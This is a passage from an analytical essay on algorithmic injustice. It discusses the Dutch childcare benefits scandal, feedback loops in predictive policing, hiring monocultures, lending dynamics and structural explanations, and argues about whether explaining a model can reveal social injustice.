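Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The agency had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not an accusation was sound. The agency's own later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that in some procedures officials stopped a benefit on the same day that they sent the reminder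 for missing documents, although the law required them to wait until the deadline in the reminder had passed.

Few parents made a formal challenge. The model selected almost 93,000 applications for the two benefits, and officials cut or stopped the payment in 60 to 70 per cent of them. These cases led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The agency's reviewers judged that 441 of the 448 letters they examined about childcare benefit clearly stated which information the parent should send. Both accounts may be true, since a parent can receive a list of documents to send without learning what the official suspects.

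In the files the reviewers sampled, 46 of the 67 childcare parents who objected or asked for a review succeeded. So the procedure could correct an official's mistake for those who used it. It helped much less when a parent really had missed a small payment, because under the strict reading of the law the official had made no mistake.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

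### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling in the algorithm. The full report more carefully calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

The official figures support the report. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021. If all of these parents count as recognised victims, the model selected at most 29 per cent of the total, and some of those only for a check on their rent benefit. The model may have had effects beyond its own selections, because the agency also passed its scores to fraud investigators. The accounting firm PwC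 found in 2023 that sharing the scores in joint projects with other bodies had not directly led to cuts.

In its 2024 study, the agency compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 from an older check, which picked out parents who received large amounts. Each set included 100 files chosen because the parents were recognised victims. Among the other 500 files in each set, the reviewers found 146 victims in the model's set and 145 in the comparison set. They also found no sign that officials had generally treated the model's cases more harshly.

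That is good evidence that a family could be ruined without the model, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless. The agency was studying itself, although two outside professors supervised the work. The reviewers also drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, from stopped benefits to increased ones, so their sample can't show whether the model's selections led to cuts more often than the older check did.

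Officials could mark a parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application straight to a manual check, and their guidelines left the choice largely to them. They marked 233 of the 600 parents whom the model had selected and 186 of the comparison group. The difference was large among parents whose benefit they had stopped. They marked 91 out of 100 of those the model had selected and 51 out of 100 of those in the comparison group. The mark rarely led to new demands for evidence. The reviewers found no information about nationality in the files, so they couldn't test whether officials used the mark more often against some groups than others.

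The agency used the same kind of model for childcare and rent benefits, so comparing the two gives a better idea of what the rules did. Among the cases the model selected, 11.8 per cent of childcare cases ended with the label of intent or gross negligence, compared with 0.9 per cent of rent cases. The agency's study suggests that the automatic threshold may explain the difference, since childcare debts were larger.

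For a parent who has made a small mistake, the model and the rule combine by multiplication:

expected loss = P(check) × P(official finds the mistake | check) × amount reclaimed

Suppose two parents each received €12,000 and made the same mistake, which an official would be certain to find in a check. The model gives the Dutch parent a 2 per cent chance of a check and the parent without Dutch nationality a 4 per cent chance. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the agency reclaims the full €12,000, so their expected losses are €240 and €480. If it reclaimed only the €300 that the mistake was worth, they would be €6 and €12. If it instead kept the all-or-nothing rule but removed nationality from the model, so that each parent had a 3 per cent chance of a check, each would have an expected loss of €360 and the total would still be €720. These numbers are invented, but the total would stay the same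 in practice if the agency kept checking as many applications as its staff could handle and found mistakes just as often.

### Faults of policy and faults of AI

A defender of AI could blame all of this on policy. Parliament and the agency made the repayment rule, the college set its advising budget, and HMRC chose to stop payments before asking questions. A paper form with the same consequences would have done the same damage.

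This account of the Dutch repayments is mostly right, and the older check on large benefits is close to that paper form. But the account doesn't work for nationality. A parent whom the model selected for a check partly because she wasn't Dutch suffered discrimination even if the official found everything in order and paid her in full. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the agency had mistaken the model's estimates of the risk of error for estimates of the risk of fraud.

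An inspector could also have found the nationality indicator by examining the model. Explaining the model would therefore have revealed part of the injustice, which counts against the strong version of the thesis. The inspector's job would probably be harder with a neural network, because the network might rely on proxy features instead.

For the rest of the harm, the defender's argument supports the modest version. If an all-or-nothing rule drove families into debt, an account of the model's weights can't explain why they lost so much. The argument does show, however, that the point also applies outside neural networks, and even outside AI.

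What an institution would do without the model also matters. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this and give the example of American courts, where the alternative to a risk score is a judge's discretion. New Jersey largely replaced that discretion with a risk assessment in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial has since fallen by 67 per cent, though other reforms in the same period make it hard to tell how much of the fall the tool caused. In the Netherlands, the alternative included officials who searched their databases by nationality. The benefits agency gave up its model for good in 2020, but maintains that it can't check every application by hand. By the end of 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit.

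## Feedback loops and the combined effect of many systems

Most of the injustices described so far can be seen in a single decision, such as stopping someone's benefit or classifying a patient as healthy, but others appear only across many decisions. In a feedback loop, decisions based on a model shape the data it is later trained on, so a small error can grow. When many institutions use similar models, the same people may be turned away everywhere, even if each institution turns away no more people than before.

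### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. By chance, police records list 101 incidents in the first and 99 in the second. Every day a model sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds and records 10 more wherever it goes. After 100 days, the records list 1,101 incidents in the first district and 99 in the second. Anyone who relied on these records would conclude that the first district has about eleven times as much crime.

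No single day's decision looks wrong, because the patrol went where the most crime had been recorded and every incident it found was real. On the morning of day 50, a faithful explanation of the model's choice would be that the first district has 591 recorded incidents and the second has 99. A reader would need the patrol log, which is not an input to the model, to learn that 490 of the 591 were recorded only because the patrol was there.

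A department would probably not follow such a crude rule. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less extreme one, in which patrols visit each district in proportion to its share of the records. They modelled the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

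When crime is equal, each district's share of the patrols settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 101 and 99, the first district ends up with between 44 and 57 per cent of patrols about 95 per cent of the time. The patrols do not all end up in one district, but however long the police patrol, they never find out that the districts have equal crime.

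When crime is unequal, the chance that the next recorded incident comes from district A is

n_A × λ_A / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n is the number of incidents on record and λ is the chance of finding one on a visit. A district with more crime gains records faster, which brings more patrols and therefore more records. If a visit finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100 per cent. A fair allocation would give B 52.4 per cent.

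The theorem describes the very long run. If each district starts with 100 incidents, it would take trillions of recorded incidents for B to reach even 90 per cent. Deleting old incidents from the records speeds this up, because each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts where each incident had a 1 per cent chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to one district, which had only 56.7 per cent of the crime.

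Their correction is to throw some records away. If a share p of patrols goes to district A, the department discards a share p of the incidents that officers find there, and a share 1 − p of those they find in B. The chances of adding an incident on a given day are then

district A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
district B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p × (1 − p) is the same for both districts, so the records grow in proportion to actual crime. In the simulations, patrols then settled close to the right shares. The department can apply this correction without altering the model, but it must keep sending some patrols to both districts. Under the crude rule, p is 1, so the department would discard everything from the first district and still learn nothing about the second. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

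Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime where no patrol has been. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols, which is close to the correct share. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much of the record comes from police patrols.

### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

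Much of the evidence concerns PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime using a method developed for earthquakes. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its area, and the increase fades with time. PredPol is not a neural network, but a neural network retrained on the same records would also miss crime that goes unrecorded.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the Oakland police. Two mainly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, a disparity that came from bias already in the records. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent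 more incidents wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted an increasing concentration of crime in those places.

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. She added that the feedback result holds wherever drug users live, which answers the second objection. The first objection still has some merit, because police discover much drug crime themselves but usually learn of burglaries from victims.

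A randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions tested the burglary case. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas without knowing whether a PredPol-style algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two methods in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but no more than expected given the higher crime rate there.

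The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more biased than an analyst would, but it provides little evidence about feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The algorithm and the analysts also took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that patrols introduced into the records could have affected both.

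Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Both predictive policing and ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was densest, produced feedback loops. The predictive systems were more accurate and on average less biased than hot-spot policing, but their bias grew faster. In some runs the surplus patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so a loop doesn't always work against the group one would expect.

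The case for runaway loops in real policing therefore rests mainly on mathematics and simulation. To detect one, researchers would need dated patrol logs and a record of whether a resident reported each incident or an officer found it. They would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the usual patrols, such as a victim survey or a few patrols sent at random.

### The same rejection from every employer

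Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the share of people whom all five reject is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If they all use one model with the same cut-off, it is 50 per cent. Each employer's rejection rate and any explanation it could give are the same in both cases. SHAP would attribute the same −0.15 to the candidate's career gap whether or not the other four employers had bought the same model, because their decisions are not among the model's inputs.

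When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) worried that a monoculture could lead the same people or groups to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They called the extent to which this happens outcome homogenization. Models may not need to be identical for this to happen if they share components. In the paper's tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on the adaptation method.

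Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can make worse hires when both adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the human judgements it replaces. In their model, each firm hires one person from the same pool, ranking the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, instead of a second opinion from its own evaluator.

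The proof looks at a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm does better with its own evaluator. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, and the expected total quality of the two hires is

both use the algorithm: U_H + U_AH
both use humans: U_H + U_HH

Here U_H is the quality of the first hire when the first firm uses a human. U_AH is the quality of the second hire when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses a human, and U_HH is the quality of the second hire when both use a human. U_HH is larger than U_AH because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than it is at this point, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but both would do better on average if neither had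 it.

The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare. This loss concerns the quality of hires, not what happens to a rejected applicant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the arithmetic of the five employers. When an employer's first choice takes another job, the employer moves down its list, so someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared model changes which ten people miss out, and the paper accepts that this would be especially worrying if they came mainly from one race or gender. With separate rankings, someone who misses out this year has a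 fresh chance next year, but if every firm keeps using the same model, the same ten people could miss out repeatedly.

### Measuring failure across systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often competing products fail the same person. They arranged test results in a grid with a row for each test item and a column for each product, and marked every error with a 1. Ordinary evaluations report each product's error rate, which is the average of its column. A row filled with 1s is a systemic failure, meaning that no available product works for that item, and it can't be detected from the column averages.

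The data covered commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which generally used neural networks for such tasks. The table compares the observed rate of systemic failure in three of the eleven datasets with the product of the three error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
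| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some of the excess may occur because some items are hard for any system, but Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the faces that all three products got wrong.

Improving individual products did little to help the people whom every product failed. When a product improved from one year to the next, only about 10 per cent of the items it newly got right were ones both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27 per cent of those it could have fixed. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on WAIMAI, none of them on items that both competitors had missed. In a separate test on skin images, the models agreed more on darker skin, both when they were right and when they were wrong.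 Dermatologists agreed with one another more than the models did overall, but their level of agreement was about the same across skin tones.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, which may not be a neural network, to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random players. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

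Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none, as were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent of those who applied to four would have received no recommendation. Rejection rates vary between positions, but a baseline that allows for this also gave significantly lower figures than those observed.

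The team then reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejection by every firm was no more common there than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reliance on a single vendor accounts for the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards their explanation. The experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even independent employers would often reject the same weak ones. The study had no measure of ability, so it could not separate the two explanations.

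When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But few people can apply for every job. Applicants who chose among positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

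Totals can also hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. In 10.6 per cent of positions, however, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

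Employers who choose different language models may get less variety than they expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

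The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interview the top-rated quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. That figure would be 0.3 per cent if each employer picked applicants independently at random, and 75 per cent if all the employers used the same model. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably poor fits for the job.

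When Kim and colleagues let employers move down their lists until they had filled their vacancies, monoculture had advantages for applicants. Those who found work got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because the applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from. A shared model also made it less important to apply widely, which helps people who don't have time to send many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by seven with random choices.

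Finding out whether the same people are rejected everywhere requires records that link one person's results across employers. The annual workforce reports that American employers send to their regulator contain only anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow a person from one employer to another. A large vendor's files are one of the few sources that contain these links.

### Lending and inequality over time

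Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model what a lender's decisions do to borrowers' later prospects. Each person has a probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is at or above a threshold. An approved borrower who pays on time gains k, which is added to π. One who pays late loses c × k, where c is the severity of the penalty. A refused applicant's π stays the same. For an approved borrower, the average change is

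k × [ π − c × (1 − π) ]

This is positive only if π is greater than c / (1 + c). Suppose k is 0.05 and c is 2, so a late payment does twice as much damage as a timely one does good. On average, a borrower with a 90 per cent chance of paying on time gains 3.5 percentage points, one with a 70 per cent chance gains half a point, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses a point. A lender who cared about the last borrower's prospects would refuse her.

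In this example, a threshold of two-thirds gives both groups the largest average gain, but it doesn't make them equal. More members of the better-off group pass it, and those with the highest chances gain most. Zhang and Hosoi conclude that, if one group starts with better chances throughout, changing the threshold either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. Each person the lender approves eventually either becomes certain to pay or falls below the threshold and stays there.

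If the penalty c falls from 2 to 1, the borrower with a 60 per cent chance of repaying gains a point on average instead of losing one, and the lender can approve her without harming her. Governments can lower c by letting borrowers postpone payments in a crisis, or by limiting how far one late payment damages a credit record. They can also make it less likely that a tenant is evicted after one missed payment.

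The researchers compared three policies over 20 rounds: changing only the thresholds, lowering c for everyone, and lowering c twice as far for the disadvantaged group alone. Policymakers who cared mainly about equality often did best by changing thresholds, because this could equalize the groups by harming the better-off one. Those who cared more about overall improvement usually did better by lowering c, often for the disadvantaged group alone. In a simulation based on Massachusetts mortgage data, when c was above 1 and there was enough money to reduce it substantially, the best policy was to lower it for everyone. When c was below 1, even without intervention, both Black and white applicants eventually became certain to pay.

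The model's pessimistic results follow partly from its assumptions. One is that refused applicants never improve their prospects by other means, so anyone who falls below the threshold stays there. Another is that the lender reassesses everyone in every round, which mortgage lenders don't do. The conclusion about c depends less on these assumptions, since a smaller penalty helps any borrower who sometimes pays late.

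An explanation of the lender's score might correctly tell a refused applicant that her income was too low and she had missed two payments. It would not include c, because c depends on what credit agencies, landlords and courts do after a late payment. To estimate c, researchers would have to follow borrowers for years after they fall behind. They would also have to follow refused applicants, for whom the lender has no repayment records.

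## Whether a perfect explanation of the model would explain the injustice

An explanation of a lender's score leaves out the penalty for late payments. Whether that is a defect depends on what an explanation should contain, which philosophers of social science were debating long before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

### One A for fifty students

Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) borrows an example from a 1981 book by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Before the final exam, an instructor decides that a class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. A better explanation of her grade than the quality of her paper is that she wrote the best paper in a class where the instructor would give only one A. If all fifty students had written original and thoughtful papers, 49 would still have missed the A.

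Garfinkel treats explanations as answers to questions, and most questions contain an unstated "rather than". If the question is why Mary, rather than Barack Obama, got the A, the answer is that she took the exam and he didn't. If the question is why Mary, rather than her classmate Bob, got it, the answer has to compare their papers. Each answer must state a difference between what happened and the alternative. The grading curve restricts the alternatives. With three possible grades, there are 3⁵⁰ ways to grade fifty students, and fewer than one in 200 million of these fits the curve. Explaining each grade separately by the quality of the paper ignores that restriction.

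Explanations of this kind can also hold under a wider range of conditions. Haslanger imagines hiding a treat in a ball and throwing the ball for her dog. It rolls into a gully, taking the treat with it. Knowing that the treat was inside a ball that rolled downhill is more useful than tracing the treat's path inch by inch. That explanation would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger, and it suggests that she could have saved the treat by catching the ball.

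### Three explanations of women's disadvantage

Haslanger then compares three explanations of why women remain economically disadvantaged relative to men. The biologistic explanation is that women are innately less equipped for high-paying jobs. The individualistic explanation is that more women than men prefer time with their children to a high-paying job, and choose accordingly. The structural explanation is that women occupy positions in a self-perpetuating economic structure that disadvantages them.

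Stated that briefly, the structural answer nearly repeats the question. Haslanger fills it in with a story from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. Lisa and Larry are equally talented, educated and experienced, and neither has any prejudice about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. With invented salaries of $60,000 for Larry and $45,000 for Lisa, the family is $15,000 a year better off if Lisa stays at home than if Larry does. So Lisa leaves her job. Larry's career advances, and he gains more power in the relationship. Employers notice that women often leave and become reluctant to trust them with demanding jobs. That keeps women's pay low, and the next couple faces the same calculation.

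The wage gap explains why Lisa quit rather than Larry. She did quit because she wanted the best for her family, but Larry wanted that too, so her motive doesn't explain the difference between them. The choice of explanation also affects what people think justice requires. Haslanger argues that if women's preferences explained the pattern, others would only have to respect their choices, and at most the wage gap would need correcting. The structural explanation reveals the further problem that women can have good reason to choose options that keep them subordinate.

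The example favors the structural explanation because it assumes that Lisa and Larry don't differ in talent or attitude. It shows that a structure can produce the pattern without any such difference, but how much real disadvantage arises this way is an empirical question.

### A hiring model and its auditors

Smart and Kasirzadeh apply the same reasoning to machine learning. In their invented example, a technology company's model keeps recommending men over women for senior executive jobs. A SHAP explanation attributes this to experience, since a male candidate's ten years of leadership add 0.4 to his score and a female candidate's seven years add 0.2 to hers. The other women's scores have similar explanations. These explanations are correct but incomplete, like the remark that Mary wrote a good paper.

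A team of auditors then finds three things. The first is the company's mostly male hiring history, which Smart and Kasirzadeh describe as part of a cycle: because few women are executives, people go on thinking that men suit these jobs better. Next, the auditors find the penalty of 0.1 for each year of career gap. From the figures in the example, one can work out what this costs each sex on average:

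women: 40% × 2.5 years × 0.1 = 0.10
men: 10% × 1 year × 0.1 = 0.01

Finally, the model doesn't use where candidates live or where the jobs are, although caring for a family often limits women to jobs that are close to home or have flexible hours. SHAP can't reveal this last problem, because location isn't among the model's features.

An auditor who knew each candidate's sex could find the difference in penalties by comparing the average SHAP values for women and men. That would still be a model-level explanation, with one extra column of data. It would not explain why women have longer gaps or show whether a gap makes anyone a worse executive.

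Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest four remedies. The company could cap what continuous experience adds to a score at 0.2, or add a feature that rewards varied careers. It could add 500 profiles of successful executives with career gaps to the training data, at least half of them women. It could also require a person to review any candidate whose score drops by more than 0.2 mainly because of gaps. A woman with the average gap of 2.5 years would qualify, since her score drops by 0.25.

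None of these remedies changes who looks after children, and an engineer who saw the gap penalty in a SHAP explanation could have thought of the cap without any sociology. The structural explanation adds a reason to adopt the cap, which is that the gaps largely reflect how families divide care. An employer might reply that people with gaps do perform worse in these jobs. The company would need evidence about performance to settle that, and the example doesn't include any.

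From this, Smart and Kasirzadeh draw the modest conclusion that social structures "partially explain" a model's outputs, and they accept that structural explanations are not always useful. They make a slightly stronger suggestion about some socially important uses, where they think the most important constraints on a model's behaviour may lie outside the model.

### The argument in four premises

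One can reconstruct the case as follows.

1. Some decisions based on a model are unjust because of facts outside the model.
2. A model-level explanation contains only facts about the model, its inputs and its internal workings.
3. An explanation of an injustice has to include the facts that make the decision unjust.
4. In some of these cases, nobody could work out the outside facts from the model, its inputs and its internal workings.

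It follows that some injustices have no adequate model-level explanation, however accurate the explanation is.

The health care algorithm that predicted costs is good evidence for the first premise, because its selections were unjust only given that Black patients received less care for the same illness. Other injustices are easier to see in the model. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a single counterfactual, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", may be all a person needs to know to demand that someone review a decision.

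They contrast this with the case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Perhaps Behm would have got an interview with better test results. But to establish discrimination, he would also have to show that his disorder caused the poor results and that the disorder didn't matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it hadn't affected his performance. Another candidate with the same scores and the same counterfactual explanation might have no such evidence.

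The race case counts against the strong version of the thesis, though not against the first premise, which is only about some decisions. A defender of the strong version could reply that even the counterfactual about race is not enough, since the rule against racial discrimination isn't in the model either. That standard is too strict, because under it a detective's account of who killed the victim and how would not explain a murder unless it included a theory of why killing is wrong.

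The second premise is true by definition, but people sometimes avoid it by broadening the meaning of "model". Smart and Kasirzadeh open with a quotation from Reigeluth and Castelle, who suggest treating the developer, the model and the social relations around them together as the machine learner. An explanation of all that might well account for an injustice, but SHAP and circuit analysis don't provide one. Anyone who defines "model" this broadly therefore still accepts the argument's conclusion.

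The third premise follows from Garfinkel's account, in which explaining why a decision was unjust means finding how it differs from a similar decision that would have been just. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because a model's weights might contain traces of the society that produced its data.

### Two worlds with the same records

Two hypothetical worlds each have two groups of patients and a hospital programme that admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $3,500. In world A, both groups are equally ill, but hospitals spend less on each condition in group 2. In world B, hospitals spend the same on each condition in both groups, but group 2 is healthier.

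| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions, group 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average number of conditions, group 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Spending per condition, group 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Spending per condition, group 2 | $700 | $1,000 |
| Average recorded cost, group 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Average recorded cost, group 2 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Conditions needed for a place, group 1 | more than 3.5 | more than 3.5 |
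| Conditions needed for a place, group 2 | more than 5 | more than 3.5 |

The argument requires the individual records in the two worlds to match, as well as the averages. Suppose that each group 2 patient in world A with n conditions has a counterpart in world B with 0.7 × n, where a mild condition counts as a fraction of a severe one. Hospitals spend $700 × n on each of these two patients. If the records contain only each patient's group and yearly costs, the files in the two worlds are identical line by line.

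Write D for the records, f for the model that training produces from them, and E for any method of model-level explanation. If developers in both worlds use the same training procedure and the same random starting weights, then

D_A = D_B, so f_A = f_B, so E(f_A, D_A) = E(f_B, D_B)

For instance, suppose that the model predicts each patient will cost the same as last year, and that the groups are equally large. For a group 2 patient who cost $2,800, SHAP assigns −$600 to last year's cost in both worlds, because the overall average is $3,400. In both worlds, a counterfactual explanation is that she would have got a place if her care had cost just over $700 more. Mechanistic interpretability would also give the same explanation in both worlds, since the weights are the same.

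Yet only world A denies equal help to people with equal need. There, the programme turns away a group 2 patient with four conditions but gives a place to a group 1 patient with four. In world B, it turns group 2 patients away because they are less ill. World B may be unjust in other ways, for example if bad housing made group 1 ill. The worlds differ in how much care group 2 receives, and no fact about the model can explain that difference because the model is the same in both.

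This supports the fourth premise only where the records don't reveal how ill people are. If the hospital tested everyone's blood, the files in the two worlds would differ, and the two models might too. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem in the real algorithm because they had such evidence. A neural network that reads doctors' notes would also have far more information than a column of costs provides. But adding diagnoses to the files would not distinguish the two worlds if doctors in world A recognised only 70 per cent of the illness in group 2, because the files in both worlds would then show an average of 2.8 conditions for that group.

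The model also contributes to the injustice. If the hospital in world A selected patients with more than 3.5 conditions instead of those with high predicted costs, equally ill patients would have equal access to the programme. This injustice depends on both unequal treatment and selection by cost, so removing either would end it. An explanation of the model can identify only the selection by cost.

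Someone who mistakes one world for the other could make matters worse. Suppose the hospital lowers the cut-off for group 2 to $2,450. In world A this is right, because patients in both groups now need more than 3.5 conditions. In world B it admits group 2 patients with 2.5 conditions while turning away group 1 patients with 3.4. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) warn against this kind of mistake in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They compare fairness metrics to an approach in political philosophy that imagines a perfectly just world and measures how far reality departs from it. The same departure can have different causes, and a policy that merely closes the gap can make the problem worse. They prefer the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's approach, which starts from an actual injustice and looks for its causes to decide what to do about it and who should do it.

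### What outcome data cannot distinguish

The two-worlds example resembles an older mathematical result. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion of equal opportunity and a stricter one, equalized odds, which requires error rates to be equal across groups, both among people who repay and among people who don't. They also proved that no test of this general type can distinguish two scenarios that most people would judge differently.

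Both scenarios have two groups of equal size, with A equal to 1 for one group and −1 for the other. In Scenario I, people's chance of repaying a loan depends on their group, and a feature X₂, such as their financial activity, reflects whether they will repay. The most accurate score adds a point for members of one group and subtracts one for members of the other. In Scenario II, the groups differ in wealth, X₃, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth.

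Scenario I: score = A + X₂
Scenario II: score = X₃

The score in Scenario I looks like profiling, whereas using wealth to predict repayment doesn't seem directly discriminatory. But Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that, in both scenarios, the chance of repaying at a score of r is

1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

An applicant who scores 0.5 therefore has a 73 per cent chance of repaying in either scenario, whatever her group. In both scenarios, about 88 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other repay. Group, score and repayment vary together in exactly the same way, so any test that uses only those three quantities, as many of the usual fairness metrics do, must give the same result for both scores.

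Explaining a model can reveal something that a fairness metric misses. Here, feature attribution would show that one score uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language people speak at home, and that the other uses wealth. A reader who knows what these features mean would have good reason to object to the first score.

This advantage is limited. Hardt and colleagues imagine a file that contains all the features, with group membership as X₁, where X₃ = X₁ + X₂ for everyone and the data fit both causal stories. An explanation could show which columns a model uses, but not whether wealth determines who repays. In the two-worlds example, even the columns are the same.

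### Causal models and their assumptions

One response is to represent the social causes explicitly in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers have used such graphs to define discrimination more precisely. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) begins with a well-known dispute about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Once the figures are adjusted for department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

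Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a "resolving variable" if we accept its influence as non-discriminatory. Discrimination is unresolved when a chain of arrows leads from sex to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Someone who thinks schools unfairly steer girls away from certain subjects might not accept department choice as resolving. We can't settle whether it is resolving from the admissions data, because that is a judgement about what is fair.

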